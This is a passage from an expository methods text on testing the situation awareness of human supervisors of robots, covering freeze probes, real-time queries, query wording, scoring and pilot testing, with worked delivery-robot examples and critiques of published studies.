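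The unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the interviewers explained Endsley's model beforehand and asked how required awareness fluctuates, which assumes that it does. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees also worked in robotics research or engineering, and several described the same systems. Their examples are more persuasive than the number who agreed. A search robot in steady contact on flat ground needs less attention than the same robot beside a ditch, so it would be odd to test its supervisor the same way in both situations.

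Senaratne and colleagues describe five ways in which actual and required awareness can differ. A freeze probe doesn't detect all of them equally well.

| Gap | Example with the delivery robots | What a freeze probe would find |
|---|---|---|
| Latency: learning something late | The supervisor notices after 40 seconds that Robot B is stuck | A wrong answer, but only if the freeze falls within those 40 seconds |
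| Loss: never learning it | The supervisor never notices | A wrong answer at any freeze while Robot B is stuck |
| Inaccuracy: a false belief | The supervisor thinks Robot B is recharging | A wrong answer, which also reveals the false belief |
| Incompleteness: knowing only part | The supervisor knows that Robot B has stopped but not why | Right at level 1, wrong at level 2 |
| Excess: knowing more than necessary | The supervisor has memorised every robot's speed | A higher score, if the queries ask about speed |

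Delayed action caused by latency was the most common problem in the interviews, but random freezes easily miss a gap that lasts less than a minute. Excess awareness raises the test score, which is a problem if it does harm, though there is little evidence that it does. Senaratne and colleagues suggest that it leads to overload and fatigue, but none of the interviewees gave a specific example.

The HRI-SA experiment measured latency directly, as the time from when a robot needed help until the supervisor had dealt with the need. Thirty people supervised simulated search robots, one robot in a tunnel and two in a more complicated cave. The robots needed manual control at low roofs and narrow passages, and sometimes new directions at junctions. The supervisors also had at most a minute to check each object that a robot reported. In the cave, the screen showed camera pictures from only one of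 the two robots, which the researchers expected to delay help for the other.

This ties the test to what the supervisor needs to know at that moment, but the delay can have causes other than unawareness. A supervisor may notice at once that a robot has reached a low roof, but leave it there for a minute because the other robot is in greater trouble. Judged by the delay alone, this sensible decision would look like a lapse in awareness. A query during that minute would show that the supervisor knew about the waiting robot, so the two measures work well together.

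### Fitting queries and scores to the moment

A fixed list of queries gives everyone the same test and stops the researcher from choosing queries that favour one display after seeing how the run is going. But a list short enough to use at every freeze will be either too general for a crisis or too detailed for a quiet spell.

In the interviews, people wanted a broad picture of the mission at all times, and details about a robot mainly when it was not behaving as expected. A researcher could therefore compromise by asking at every freeze roughly where each robot is, whether it is making progress and whether any robot needs help, then choosing the remaining queries to suit the situation. For example, if Robot B has stopped at a kerb, the researcher might ask whether it can climb the kerb by itself. The researcher need not ask about the height of the next kerb while the robot is travelling along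 an empty pavement.

A query chosen to fit the situation can reveal what the situation is. If participants get a query about kerbs only when a robot is stuck at one, they will soon learn to answer that the robot is stuck. The researcher should sometimes ask the same query about a robot that is crossing kerbs without difficulty. Writing down the rules for choosing queries before the study also helps ensure that people in the same situation get the same queries whichever display they use.

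Supervisors at the same minute of a run can be in different situations. In the HRI-SA experiment, the researchers fixed where robots would need help, but when they needed it depended on each robot's route and on how quickly people responded. During a freeze at 7:40, one supervisor might be dealing with a low roof while another had nothing to do. To compare how well people understand a robot in trouble, it is better to trigger some freezes when the robot reaches the obstacle, and to include enough others that participants can't predict them.

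Probe questions need different wording when the supervisor has lost contact with a robot. Several interviewees described losing communication just when a robot might be in danger and they needed to know more about it. Asking "Where is Robot B now?" is then unfair, because nobody could know. A fairer question is "Where was Robot B when it last reported, and how long ago was that?" A supervisor who knows the answer can decide whether to send another robot after it.

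A score that gives every fact the same weight can hide whether a supervisor is ready to act. Suppose Robot B has stopped halfway across a road and is waiting for someone to confirm that it can go on, while the other two robots are running normally. Ines and Tom get six queries.

| Query | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| What is Robot A's battery charge? | Wrong | Right |
| Which customer will Robot A reach next? | Right | Right |
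| How fast is Robot C going? | Wrong | Right |
| Which street will Robot C take next? | Right | Right |
| Where is Robot B? | Right | Wrong |
| What does Robot B need? | Right | Wrong |
| Correct answers | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Their scores are equal, but only Ines knows that a robot is standing in the road. If each query about Robot B counts three times as much as the others, Ines gets 8 points out of 10 and Tom gets 4. Ten minutes earlier, when all three robots were moving normally, the same weights would have made no sense, so each query's weight has to depend on what is happening when it is asked.

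A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the answers can also make either Ines or Tom look better. One safeguard is to have experienced supervisors watch recordings of the freezes and mark which facts mattered, without knowing what participants answered or which display they used. The researcher can then report separate scores for the facts that mattered at that moment and for the rest. Ines has 2 of 2 and 2 of 4, and Tom has 0 of 2 and 4 of 4. This is clearer than a weighted total, and nobody has to decide how much more one fact should count than another.

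Supervisors can also change what they need to know. Some interviewees stopped one robot while they helped another, or slowed a robot down to get time to think. One ran a robot at a quarter of its speed after realising they did not know enough about what was happening. If Tom stops Robots A and C before helping Robot B, predicting where they will be in two minutes is trivial, so Tom's level 3 score goes up. Ines keeps all three moving and faces harder queries, but may deliver more parcels. Researchers should therefore record when supervisors stop or slow the robots, and compare answers from moments when the robots were doing similar things.

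## Wording questions so that a study can tell groups apart

A query can cover something a supervisor needs to know and still fail to show that one group is more aware than another. It may be so easy that nearly everyone gets it right, or so hard that nearly everyone gets it wrong. People may interpret it differently. Or the difference between the groups may have no effect on whether people know the answer.

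### Easy, medium and very hard queries

Suppose a researcher compares two displays for the supervisors of the three delivery robots. Supervisors check each robot every 40 seconds with the old display and every 20 seconds with the new one. They remember what they last saw, so they can answer a query about Robot B if they have checked it since the answer last changed.

| Query | Last change before the freeze | Know the answer with old display | Know the answer with new display |
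|---|---|---|---|
| Has Robot B left the depot? | 10 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| Which street is Robot B in? | 16 seconds | 40% | 80% |
| Is Robot B steering left or right? | 1 second | 2.5% | 5% |

For example, if Robot B turned into its street 16 seconds ago, 40% of supervisors with the old display (16 ÷ 40) have checked it since.

Supervisors with the new display check twice as often in every row, so the difference in awareness is always the same, but only the middle query reveals it. Everyone gets the depot query right (a ceiling effect), and almost nobody knows the answer to the steering query (a floor effect). With 40 answers per display, the researcher can expect 16 people with the old display and 32 with the new one to know the street, but only one and two to know the steering.

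Guessing can disguise a floor effect. If everyone who doesn't know the answer picks left or right at random, the steering query will produce scores of about 51% and 53%. A researcher who forgot about guessing might think the query was moderately difficult.

If a query is too easy, a study needs more answers to detect a difference between two displays. For a rough estimate of how many more, assume that the better display raises the odds of a correct answer by the same small percentage on every query. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the gap between the displays is then roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Random variation is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), so it shrinks more slowly than the gap as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The number of answers needed is therefore proportional to 1 / [*p*(1 − *p*)]. A query that 90% of people get right needs 2.8 times as many answers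 as one that half get right. At 95% it needs about 5 times as many, and at 98% about 13 times.

These figures do not include the effect of guessing. With guessing included, and under the same assumption, the best score to aim for rises to about 68% for a query with four choices and about 81% for a yes-or-no query.

Researchers don't have to make every query moderately difficult. "Is any robot standing in a road?" may be worth including even if 98% of people get it right, because one wrong answer could matter more than ten errors about battery charge.

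### Eight queries about a soldier's robot

Boyce and colleagues divided 45 college students into three groups of 15 and had them monitor a simulated robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. The students could not control it. They watched its icon move along a fixed route in six scenarios, and each group had a different display:

- Group 1 saw four icons for the robot's resources (perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication), which turned green, yellow or red.
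- Group 2 also saw coloured zones on the map. Red zones marked possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult terrain, and green zones marked places where conditions were favourable.
- Group 3 saw all of this, plus icons for the expected state of each resource at the end of the route. The opacity of a zone showed whether the information about it was certain.

The researchers expected awareness to improve with each addition. They asked each of the eight queries 18 times. Some queries had two or three correct answers, and students got credit for the share of these that they selected. The averages were as follows:

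| Query | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 0.924 | 0.859 | 0.867 |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 0.793 | 0.869 | 0.763 |
| Which resource does the robot need to be least concerned about? | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.682 |
| When was the last time your current status changed? | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.643 |
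| How many hazard zones are currently visible? | 0.608 | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 0.371 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 0.308 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

Group 1's display did not show hazard zones, so it lacked the information needed to answer the last three queries. Boyce and colleagues left these queries out when they compared all three groups because they considered them unfair to the students in Group 1. They also left out the query about the number of stops, because the spread of its scores differed too much between groups for their statistical test. On the remaining four queries, the groups averaged 0.782, 0.784 and 0.760.

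Averaging all eight queries instead gives 0.63, 0.80 and 0.78. Group 1 therefore looks either as aware as the other groups or much less aware, depending on which queries are averaged.

The paper's abstract and main text also describe the result differently. According to the abstract, the queries did not yield any significant differences. In the main text, a combined test of the four shared queries was significant (p = 0.014), but follow-up comparisons on single queries were not. A combined test can detect a pattern across queries that is too weak to show in any one of them. Boyce and colleagues count the combined result as partial support for their prediction. But group 3, which had the most information, had the lowest average on those four queries, so the pattern is not the steady improvement they had predicted.

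The comparison between groups 2 and 3 has a different weakness. Only group 3 saw projections and uncertainty, but none of the eight queries in the paper's appendix is about either, so the extra information could have raised group 3's scores only indirectly. Boyce and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.978), but that is almost no evidence of whether the projections helped.

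That comparison could also have missed a drawback of the extra icons. The researchers again left out two queries for statistical reasons, and those two had the largest gaps between the groups. Group 2 did better on both, with 0.869 against 0.763 on which resources were last reduced and 0.855 against 0.792 on why. These gaps may be due to chance, but we would expect them if the extra icons had distracted group 3 from what had just happened.

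After the experiment, the students said which parts of the display they had used or found useful. In group 3, 12 of the 15 named the icons for current status, and nobody named the projected icons or the uncertainty markings. By then they had answered the same eight queries repeatedly and had learned that none required looking at the projections. A query such as "Which resource will be red at the end of the route?" would have given them a reason to look and let the researchers test whether looking helped.

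Later work on the same robot did find an effect. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) concluded in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* that how much the display revealed about the robot significantly affected awareness. In the follow-up described in the previous section, predictions improved answers to queries about the robot's future. Boyce and colleagues say that their study, with only 15 people per group, serves better as a pilot.

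### When "I don't know" is the right answer

Boyce and colleagues explain that the correct answer to a question about information missing from a display would have been "I don't know". If they marked the answers that way, Group 1's score of 0.308 on "Why were the resources reduced?" is the share of occasions on which students admitted that they could not tell, rather than a measure of their ignorance.

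The correlations between queries fit this explanation. In group 2, students who did well on the query about which resources were green also tended to do well on the one about the type of hazard (a correlation of 0.89). In group 1, students who did well on the first tended to do badly on the second (−0.58). A student who often chose "I don't know" would lose marks on the green resources, which everyone could see, and gain marks on the hazards. The hazard score would then reflect caution more than awareness, though 15 students are too few to be sure.

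The query "How many hazard zones are currently visible?" was even harder for group 1 to interpret. Their screens showed no zones, so "none" was literally true, but "I don't know" was also reasonable because the query implies that zones exist somewhere. Scores in this group varied widely (mean 0.608, standard deviation 0.405), perhaps because students interpreted the query differently.

The query about the number of stops has a similar flaw. A student at the second stop could fairly answer "two" or "one", depending on whether the current stop counts. The average scores, between 0.63 and 0.73, suggest a suitable level of difficulty, but some of that difficulty may come from the wording, just as "pedestrian right-ahead" lowered scores in the invented driving study. Even a correct answer would show only that the student had counted the interruptions, which has little to do with the robot.

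### Is it fair to ask about something only one display shows?

There is a good case for keeping the hazard queries, because the experiment tested the displays rather than the students. A soldier who can't see that the robot is in a jamming zone is less aware than one who can. A test based on what people need to know, as in Endsley and Rodgers's list for controllers, will reveal whatever a display leaves out.

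However, anyone could have predicted the result without an experiment. If only one display included the robot's serial number, its users would easily score higher on a query about serial numbers. Such a query tests whether people read and remember what the display showed. That is worth knowing, because they may ignore or forget the new information, but a higher score does not show that they understand the situation any better.

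Asking only about facts that every display shows avoids this problem but creates another. Extra information about hazards does not obviously help anyone remember which icons are green, and it may draw attention away from them. A study limited to such facts is therefore more likely to detect a new display's harms than its benefits.

The best solution is to ask about consequences that people could work out from any display, but more easily from some than from others. For the squad's robot, a researcher could ask, "Will the robot's battery be red before it reaches the end of the route?" Students in group 1 could judge from how quickly the battery had been draining. Those in group 2 could also consider the rough ground ahead, and those in group 3 could use the projection. The researcher could get the correct answer from the simulator, and no group would have to answer "I don't know".

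Group 3 would still have an advantage, because the projected icon almost gives the answer. A query about what to do is better, because in the delivery example neither the plain map nor the map with forecasts shows which robot should get help first. A supervisor has to work this out from charge, delay and danger, and the forecasts should make this easier if they are useful.

A study can include all three kinds of query if it reports them separately. Suppose supervisors with forecasts recall 85% of the forecast arrival times. They score 62% on the robots' positions, compared with 70% with the plain map, and choose the right robot to help 65% of the time, compared with 45%. These results would suggest that they read the forecasts, kept track of positions slightly less well and made better choices.

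### Queries that the experiment cannot affect

A query can also be fair to everyone but have little to do with what the experiment changed. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) studied 32 people who each worked with a simulated robot. The robot searched a building while the participant watched the street outside and reported people and vehicles. Sometimes the robot asked whether it had correctly understood who was in the street and what they were doing. In one communication style, the exchange ended with the participant's reply, while in the other, the robot then responded and could disagree.

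The simulation stopped six times per mission for eight queries. The researchers found no difference in awareness between the two styles. Four of the queries were about the robot: what it had encountered, what it was doing, its priority, and what was likely to happen to it. Another was about the participant's own priority. An argument about a passer-by would not change any of these facts, though it might distract people from them.

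The other three queries were about what the participant had seen outside, which the style may have affected. Participants identified 59% of the people in the street when the robot had the last word and 73% when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers judged it large enough to report. If scores on these three queries fell by the same 14 percentage points and nothing else changed, the average over all eight would fall by only 3/8 × 14 ≈ 5 points. The paper gives scores for each level of awareness but not for each query, so readers can't check whether these three showed a difference.

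### Choosing an answer format

A question's format determines how much guessing hides a real difference between groups. Suppose 40% of supervisors with the old display know that a van is blocking Robot C on Mill Lane, compared with 60% of those with the new one, and the rest guess.

| Format | Example | Old display | New display | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is Robot C's path blocked? | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
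| Four choices | Why has Robot C stopped? | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Map placement | Mark Robot C on the map | 43% | 62% | 19 points |
| Open recall | Describe any problem the robots have | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

These figures use the guessing formula from an earlier section and assume that a random mark on the map has a 5% chance of being close enough to count as correct. The yes-or-no query shows only half of the gap between the groups. To detect the gap as reliably as open recall does, the yes-or-no query would need about three times as many answers, and the four-choice query about 1.7 times as many.

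Open recall also has drawbacks. People may answer several yes-or-no queries in the time it takes to write one description, and a computer can mark those answers immediately. A supervisor who knows about the van may forget to mention it, or may not consider it a problem because it is about to leave. Written descriptions also need someone to decide whether an answer such as "C is held up" deserves full marks, preferably without knowing which display the supervisor used.

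Multiple choice is a compromise, but the number of choices affects how well people can score by guessing. The queries in the study of communication styles had two to seven choices. Someone guessing blindly would average 14% on the query with seven choices, 50% on each of the two queries with two, and 29% overall. Wright and colleagues asked three queries at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3, and the three screens of queries in their appendix appear to follow that order. If so, guessing would yield 21% at level 1 (perception) and 42% at level 2 (comprehension), so people who knew equally little at both levels could seem to comprehend more than they perceive.

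The answer choices should also cover everything that could happen. One query asked what the participant had seen that could affect the work, and the choices were an obstacle, an intruder, a distracting person, each pair of these, and none. Anyone who had seen all three would have had no correct choice.

The same paper shows why researchers need to state their scoring rule clearly. The main text describes one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong answer, while the appendix mentions only the point for a correct answer. Each mission had 48 queries, and the average scores were close to 24. That would mean about 75% of answers were correct under the first rule and about 50% under the second, so readers cannot tell whether the queries were too easy.

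When a query has several correct answers, its scoring needs to account for wrong selections as well as correct ones. Boyce and colleagues divided the number of correct choices a student selected by the number of correct choices available, and they mention no deduction for wrong ones. If students could select as many as they liked, anyone who selected all four resources every time would have scored 100% on the query about which were green. Marking each resource separately as green or not green would prevent this.

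Marking a map suits queries about position and makes lucky guesses rare, but some people are better with maps than others. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, had 30 people supervise a convoy of three vehicles, one of them the participant's own. Each person completed one mission without automation, one with software that kept the vehicles at the right distance, and one with software that also suggested routes. At each of five stops per mission, the screen went blank and participants answered one query on paper. Eleven of the 15 queries asked for a mark on a map, two asked for a compass direction, and two asked what was happening in a certain area.

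Average scores were 70.7% without automation, 76.0% with the first kind and 76.7% with the second, and the differences were not significant. Each condition had 150 answers, so the largest gap amounts to nine answers. Without automation, people who had done well on a test of spatial orientation scored 84.0% and the others 57.4%, a far larger gap. The test had required them to work out directions by comparing a map with a pilot's view, and some of the queries required something similar.

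The queries may therefore have partly measured map skills. That would not fully explain the gap, because automation brought the weaker group close to the stronger one even though the query format stayed the same. Perhaps people with a poor sense of direction had to concentrate so hard on managing the convoy by hand that they lost track of everything else. A researcher could separate the two explanations by having participants place a few objects on the map while the screen is still visible. Participants who make large errors even then have trouble with the format itself.

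### Questions that reveal a hazard

Some of the convoy queries gave away information that participants might not have had. "Highlight an area that currently has a fire" reveals that there is a fire, so a participant who had missed it can guess where it is, perhaps by remembering a road closure. The query also can't detect the most dangerous mistake, believing that there is no fire. "Which areas, if any, have a fire?" avoids both problems, as long as the researcher sometimes asks it when nothing is burning.

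The word "one" also makes such queries easier. If there were three hostile areas, a participant asked to highlight one would get full marks for knowing about only that one. That may be enough for a simple test of attention, but a supervisor who knew no more than that could send the convoy into either of the other two.

A "why" question almost always reveals information. Students who read "Why were the resources reduced?" learn that resources have fallen. The question "What type of hazard did the robot last go through?" also revealed the existence of hazards to group 1, whose display never showed them. A researcher can first ask whether anything has changed, then ask for the reason on a new screen that does not let people go back. If a student wrongly says that nothing has changed, the software can skip the second question and mark it as wrong.

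The answer choices can give away the correct answer as much as the question can. If three choices all mean "driving normally" and the fourth is "stuck behind a van", people will suspect that the fourth is correct. It helps if the choices are all plausible at that point in the run, similar in length and equally specific, and if each is the correct answer at some freeze.

### Trying out the queries before the study

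A pilot test can catch most of these faults. The following routine needs no elaborate equipment:

1. As with the driving queries, have several people answer while they can see the displays. If they don't nearly all agree with the researcher's key, correct the wording or the key.
2. Give the queries to people who have never seen the run. If they score well above chance, the wording or the choices reveal the answer.
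3. Ask the queries during real freezes, with people similar to those who will take part in the study. Afterwards, show them their answers and ask what they thought each query meant.
4. Cover the displays for the last minute before some freezes. Scores should fall. If they don't, people are probably working out the answer from something other than recent observation.

Here are invented results from the first three steps for five queries about the delivery robots, with 20 people in each step.

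| Query | Correct with displays visible | Correct from wording alone | Correct at a freeze | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which street is Robot B in? (four choices) | 20 | 5 | 13 | Keep |
| Has Robot B left the depot? | 20 | 10 | 20 | Drop |
| Is Robot C near the van? | 12 | 10 | 11 | Rewrite |
| Why is Robot A stuck at the kerb? (four choices) | 19 | 15 | 17 | Rewrite |
| What is Robot A's speed, to a tenth of a metre per second? | 20 | 0 | 1 | Drop or rewrite |

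People disagreed about what "near" meant, so a better query would be "Is Robot C within five metres of the van?" The query about the kerb reveals that the robot is stuck and where, and most people could guess that the kerb was too high. "What is Robot A doing now?" would be a better start. The speed query has a floor effect, and few supervisors need such precision. If speed matters, the researcher could ask whether the robot is moving at its normal speed, moving slowly or standing still.

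A pilot with 20 people can identify very easy and very hard queries but can't measure difficulty precisely. If 13 of the 20 answer a query correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so there is little reason to drop a query that scored 60% in favour of one that scored 65%.

If the pilot includes both of the displays that the study will compare, the researcher should judge each query by its combined score across the two displays, without looking at which display did better. Suppose the displays are equally good, and the pilot tries 20 queries, each with 20 answers per display and about 60% correct. By chance alone, the difference between the displays' scores on each query will have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the researcher keeps the five queries on which the new display did best, they can expect those queries to show an average advantage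 of about 19 points for it in the pilot, even though the displays are equally good.

Testing new participants in the main study removes that lucky advantage, which is why pilot answers should not count towards the results. But new participants can't correct a biased list of queries. Suppose forecasts help supervisors look ahead but make them lose track of positions. A researcher who keeps only the queries that supervisors answered better with forecasts will drop the ones about positions. The main study will then detect the improvement in looking ahead but miss the loss of position awareness, however many people take part.

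It is safer to set the criteria for keeping or dropping a query before the pilot, such as dropping it if more than 95% of answers are correct or if people who can see the displays disagree on the answer. The researcher should also check that the remaining queries cover every subject on the original list, and replace any dropped query that leaves a gap. Problems can still appear in the main study, as they did for Boyce and colleagues when some queries did not suit their statistical test. They printed the scores for all eight queries, including the ones they left out, so readers can see how much the choice affected the result.

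## Whether probes disturb the task or test memory instead

Even a well-worded query can produce a misleading score if asking it changes what the supervisor does or knows. Critics of probes raise four separate objections:

- Interrupting people changes how they do the task afterwards.
- People who expect queries pay more attention to whatever the queries cover.
- Once the displays go blank, people have to answer from memory, which they may not need at work.
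- A few stops per run miss awareness that comes and goes within seconds.

The objection that probes disturb the task and the objection that they test memory need separate evidence. For example, even if pilots fight equally well with and without pauses, their answers during the pauses may still depend mostly on how good their memories are.

### Do people perform differently after a pause?

In 1995, Endsley reported two experiments on these questions in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. One tested whether fighter pilots' answers got worse as a pause went on. The other was the simulator experiment mentioned earlier, in which pauses did no measurable harm to the pilots' performance.

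The pilots might still have flown more cautiously throughout because they knew the simulation could stop. Endsley tested this in a later study, described in the Garland and Endsley volume. Six former military pilots, with an average of 2,803 flying hours, each flew 15 simulated missions alone against four computer-controlled enemies. In five missions, they knew there would be no stop. In the other ten, they were told there might be one, and in half of those the simulation stopped once, at a random moment, for two minutes of queries. This design separates the effect of expecting a stop from the effect of the stop itself. Endsley found no significant effect of either on performance, measured by enemy aircraft shot down and the pilot's own losses.

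With only 30 missions in each condition, the study could have missed quite a large effect. Suppose pilots were shot down in 30% of missions when they expected no stop, and stops raised this to 50%. If we treat the missions as independent, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three. The result is therefore weak evidence that stops make no difference, although it is good evidence that they don't ruin performance.

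A count of aircraft shot down also might not reveal a disturbance that lasts only 10 or 20 seconds. A pause may help as well as harm, since it gives people two minutes to think about the situation. If some pilots were disrupted and others resumed with a better plan, the average might not change.

Other studies give mixed results. In an experiment by McGowan and Banbury, people did worse at a task when SAGAT interrupted it (cited in De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018, *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*). In a 2015 study of simulated submarine tracking, Loft and others found that freezes slightly raised people's ratings of their workload but did not harm their performance. Endsley's later meta-analysis also found little sign that freezes are intrusive.

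How much a freeze disturbs robot supervisors probably depends on what they were doing when the screen went blank. Someone watching three robots drive along empty pavements can easily resume the task, but a supervisor steering a robot through a narrow gap may need several seconds to recover their feel for the controls.

### Do real-time queries slow the main task?

SPAM avoids the pause but gives people a second task. A prompt first asks whether they are ready, which is supposed to keep the second task from interfering with their work. *The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control* (Zhang, 2016) reviews three experiments that tested whether the prompt does this. All three used a simplified air traffic game and students with no air traffic control experience.

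Durso and others (2006) found no significant difference between performance with and without SPAM, although all three of their measures were slightly worse with it. In a 2008 experiment, Pierce and others found that students who were answering queries took longer to accept new aircraft, gave fewer commands and guided fewer aircraft correctly to their destinations.

In a 2012 experiment, Pierce counted students' commands in 7-second periods from 21 seconds before each query's prompt to 21 seconds after it, and at equivalent times in runs without queries. Students gave significantly fewer commands with SPAM between 7 and 21 seconds after the prompt, and they handled fewer aircraft correctly over the whole run. Their workload ratings did not differ, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the disruption.

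Zhang then tested 16 air traffic management students in a more realistic simulator. Each did one 15-minute run with four SPAM queries and one without any. They gave fewer commands in the run with queries (p = 0.026) and tended to rate it as more mentally demanding (p = 0.051). Zhang concludes that the prompt may not be enough to prevent interference.

The timing is less clear than in Pierce's experiment. Zhang's main result combines the minute before each prompt with the minute after it. If the queries caused the drop, the gap between the two runs should have been larger after the prompt, but the test for this pattern was not significant (p = 0.151). The students may have held back because they expected a query, or the sample may have been too small to show the pattern.

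Fewer commands also don't necessarily mean worse control, since a good controller may need fewer. Students averaged 2.75 errors per run with queries and 2.69 without. The reported p-value of 0.903 implies a 95% confidence interval from about one fewer error per run with queries to one more, so the result doesn't rule out an increase of more than a third.

Loft and others found no such disruption from SPAM in their submarine task. A query may do little harm when the work leaves spare time, and more when time is short. Zhang notes that the ten controllers in the air traffic study by Endsley and colleagues rated freezes as more intrusive than real-time queries. People may therefore find freezes more annoying even if they give fewer commands with real-time queries.

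Self-ratings of awareness can also be misleading. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* reports that controllers interrupted by a second task scored 73 for awareness, compared with 86 for those who weren't interrupted. But the score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of the demands on attention. An interruption that made controllers feel busier would therefore lower the score even if they knew just as much about the traffic.

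### Do people watch whatever they expect to be asked about?

Endsley's study of expected stops measured combat results, so it could not show whether the pilots had changed what they looked at. A pilot might check altitude more often because of the queries and still shoot down the same number of aircraft.

The effect could be stronger for supervisors of autonomous robots, who have more freedom to choose where to look. Supervisors who expect questions about the batteries might check them more often and spend less time watching for pedestrians. The robots would still deliver their parcels, so researchers could not detect this change from the results.

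In *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making* (Gonzalez and Wimisberg, 2007), participants had plenty of opportunity to learn the queries. They ran a simulated water plant 18 times over three days, with two pauses in each run. At each pause, they had two minutes to answer as many queries as they could from a list of 18, presented in random order. Their scores improved with practice when the display was hidden during the queries.

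Gonzalez and Wimisberg suggest that the queries may have drawn people's attention to important parts of the task. But the water arrived at the same times and places in all 18 runs, so people could have improved just by learning the scenario. A group that practised without queries until the last day would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Does a hidden display turn the query into a memory test?

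The same experiment tested how much people's scores depend on memory. The display went blank during the queries for 17 participants and stayed visible for the other 19. The simulation paused in both cases.

| Type of query | Display hidden | Display visible |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as which pumps are active | 42% | 75% |
| Comprehension, such as which tanks no longer matter | 33% | 43% |
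| Projection, such as how much water will miss its deadline | 44% | 46% |
| All queries | 39% | 57% |

Hiding the display lowered people's scores by 33 percentage points on perception (level 1) queries but by only 2 on projection (level 3) queries. A person can read the state of a pump from the screen but has to work out what will happen to the water. Memory therefore seems to be a much bigger problem for level 1 queries than for level 3, at least in this task.

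Participants also took a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They judged whether letters were mirror images while remembering which way each one pointed. People who did well on this test tended to have higher awareness scores when the display was hidden (a correlation of 0.66), but the relationship was weak and not significant when it was visible (0.22). We would expect this if freeze probes partly measure memory. However, with so few people in each group, a gap this large between the two correlations could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.13 by a standard test).

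The link between working memory and awareness scores weakened with practice. Freeze probes may therefore favour people with good memories more in short studies with beginners, such as online experiments, than in studies of experienced supervisors.

Endsley found that pilots' answers stayed accurate for five or six minutes. This is evidence against steady forgetting during a freeze, but people could have forgotten a lot in the first few seconds. De Winter and colleagues cite a driving study by Gugerty in which people lost information about the positions of cars within the 14 seconds it took them to report it.

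The two findings are compatible. Suppose people know 80% of the answers when the screen goes blank and 60% from 15 seconds onwards. If they answer one query every 10 seconds for five minutes, only the first of their 30 answers comes before the drop. A graph of accuracy against delay would look almost flat, although they had forgotten a quarter of what they knew. To detect such a drop, a researcher needs many answers from the first 15 seconds, and so must ask different people different queries first.

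People can also act on information they can't report. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking and may be unable to say afterwards which gear the car was in. According to de Winter and colleagues, Endsley gives three reasons why this is only a small threat to SAGAT: people can retrieve such information from long-term memory, multiple-choice queries help them do so, and people who expect queries remember more. But the last reason supports another objection to the method, because if expecting queries improves memory, the score overstates what people would know on an ordinary day.

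Testing memory is useful when the researcher wants to know what a supervisor would remember if the screen failed, but it can make better equipment look worse. De Winter and colleagues describe a study by Walker and others in which teams planned a task by voice alone, with video or with a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the equipment provided more information, presumably because people no longer had to remember it.

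The same could happen with a new display for the delivery robots. If it shows every battery's charge in large figures, supervisors may stop memorising the charges and do worse on freeze probes. A few SPAM queries would show whether they could still find the information quickly.

### The experiment with six dials

De Winter and colleagues argue that researchers should rely less on what people remember and more on where they look. They analysed an experiment in which 86 university students watched six dials, each with a randomly moving pointer and a dashed line, for about ten minutes in all. The students had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its line, which happened about once a second, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

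The session consisted of seven 90-second videos. After each one the screen went blank, and the students drew the position of each pointer on paper. An answer counted as correct if they drew the pointer on the correct side of the line, so a guess had a 50% chance of success. They also wrote down which dial they thought they would respond to next.

The students averaged 57.7% on the pointer positions, or about 15% after correcting for guessing. They picked the next dial correctly 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They remembered very little even though the stops always came at the end of a video, so they could have prepared for them.

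De Winter and colleagues then compared two measures with performance, which they defined as the share of crossings for which a student pressed the space bar within half a second. The freeze-probe score correlated with performance at only 0.20, while the share of crossings for which the student was looking at the right dial correlated at 0.78.

These figures strongly support eye tracking in this task, but the comparison favours it because the looking score is very similar to the performance score. Both use the same crossings and the same one-second window, and it is hard to respond to a pointer without looking at it. Students pressed the bar for 61% of the crossings they looked at and 28% of those they didn't. De Winter and colleagues criticise an earlier study for correlating SAGAT scores with a test of hazard anticipation, because they considered the two measures too similar. The same criticism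 applies to their own comparison of looking at a dial with responding to it. They do say future research should test whether eye movements predict later performance.

The freeze-probe score was also much noisier than the looking score, as it came from 42 answers per student rather than about 600 crossings. If all students had the same 57.7% chance of getting each pointer right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6. By this rough estimate, only about a fifth of the variation in scores reflected real differences between students. Even if those differences had matched performance perfectly, the scores would have correlated with performance at only about 0.46. Correcting for the noise raises the observed correlation from 0.20 to about 0.43, which is still well below 0.78.

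The students also had no reason to remember what they were asked about. Once a pointer crossed its line and they pressed the bar, its exact position no longer mattered, and a fast pointer would soon move anyway. Asking where it was is like asking whether Robot B is steering left or right at this moment, the query that had a floor effect in the previous section.

This task resembles robot supervision in some ways. A supervisor with six robots also has to divide attention between them and notice when one crosses a limit, such as a minimum battery charge. De Winter and colleagues deliberately kept the task abstract to capture what different kinds of monitoring have in common. They also point out that many SAGAT studies ask equally simple questions, such as where the cars or aircraft are.

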